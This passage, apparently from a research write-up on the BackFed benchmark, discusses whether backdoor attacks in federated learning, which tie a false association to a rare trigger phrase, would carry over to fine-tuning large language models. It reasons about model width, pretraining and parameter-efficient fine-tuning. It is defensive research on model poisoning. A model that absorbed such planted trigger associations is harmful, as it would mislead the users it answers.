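These benchmarks don't test federated fine-tuning of large language models. All the models in BackFed have fewer than 20 million parameters, far fewer than current large models. Wider networks were easier to backdoor, which suggests that larger ones would have ample capacity to learn a false association with a rare phrase. But a large model is pretrained on a great deal of text about Athens, so it would start with more confident predictions of how such a sentence should continue. Many operators also fine-tune only a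 small set of added parameters, which leaves an attacker fewer parameters to alter. Results from small models trained on Reddit and tweets can't show which of these effects would matter most.
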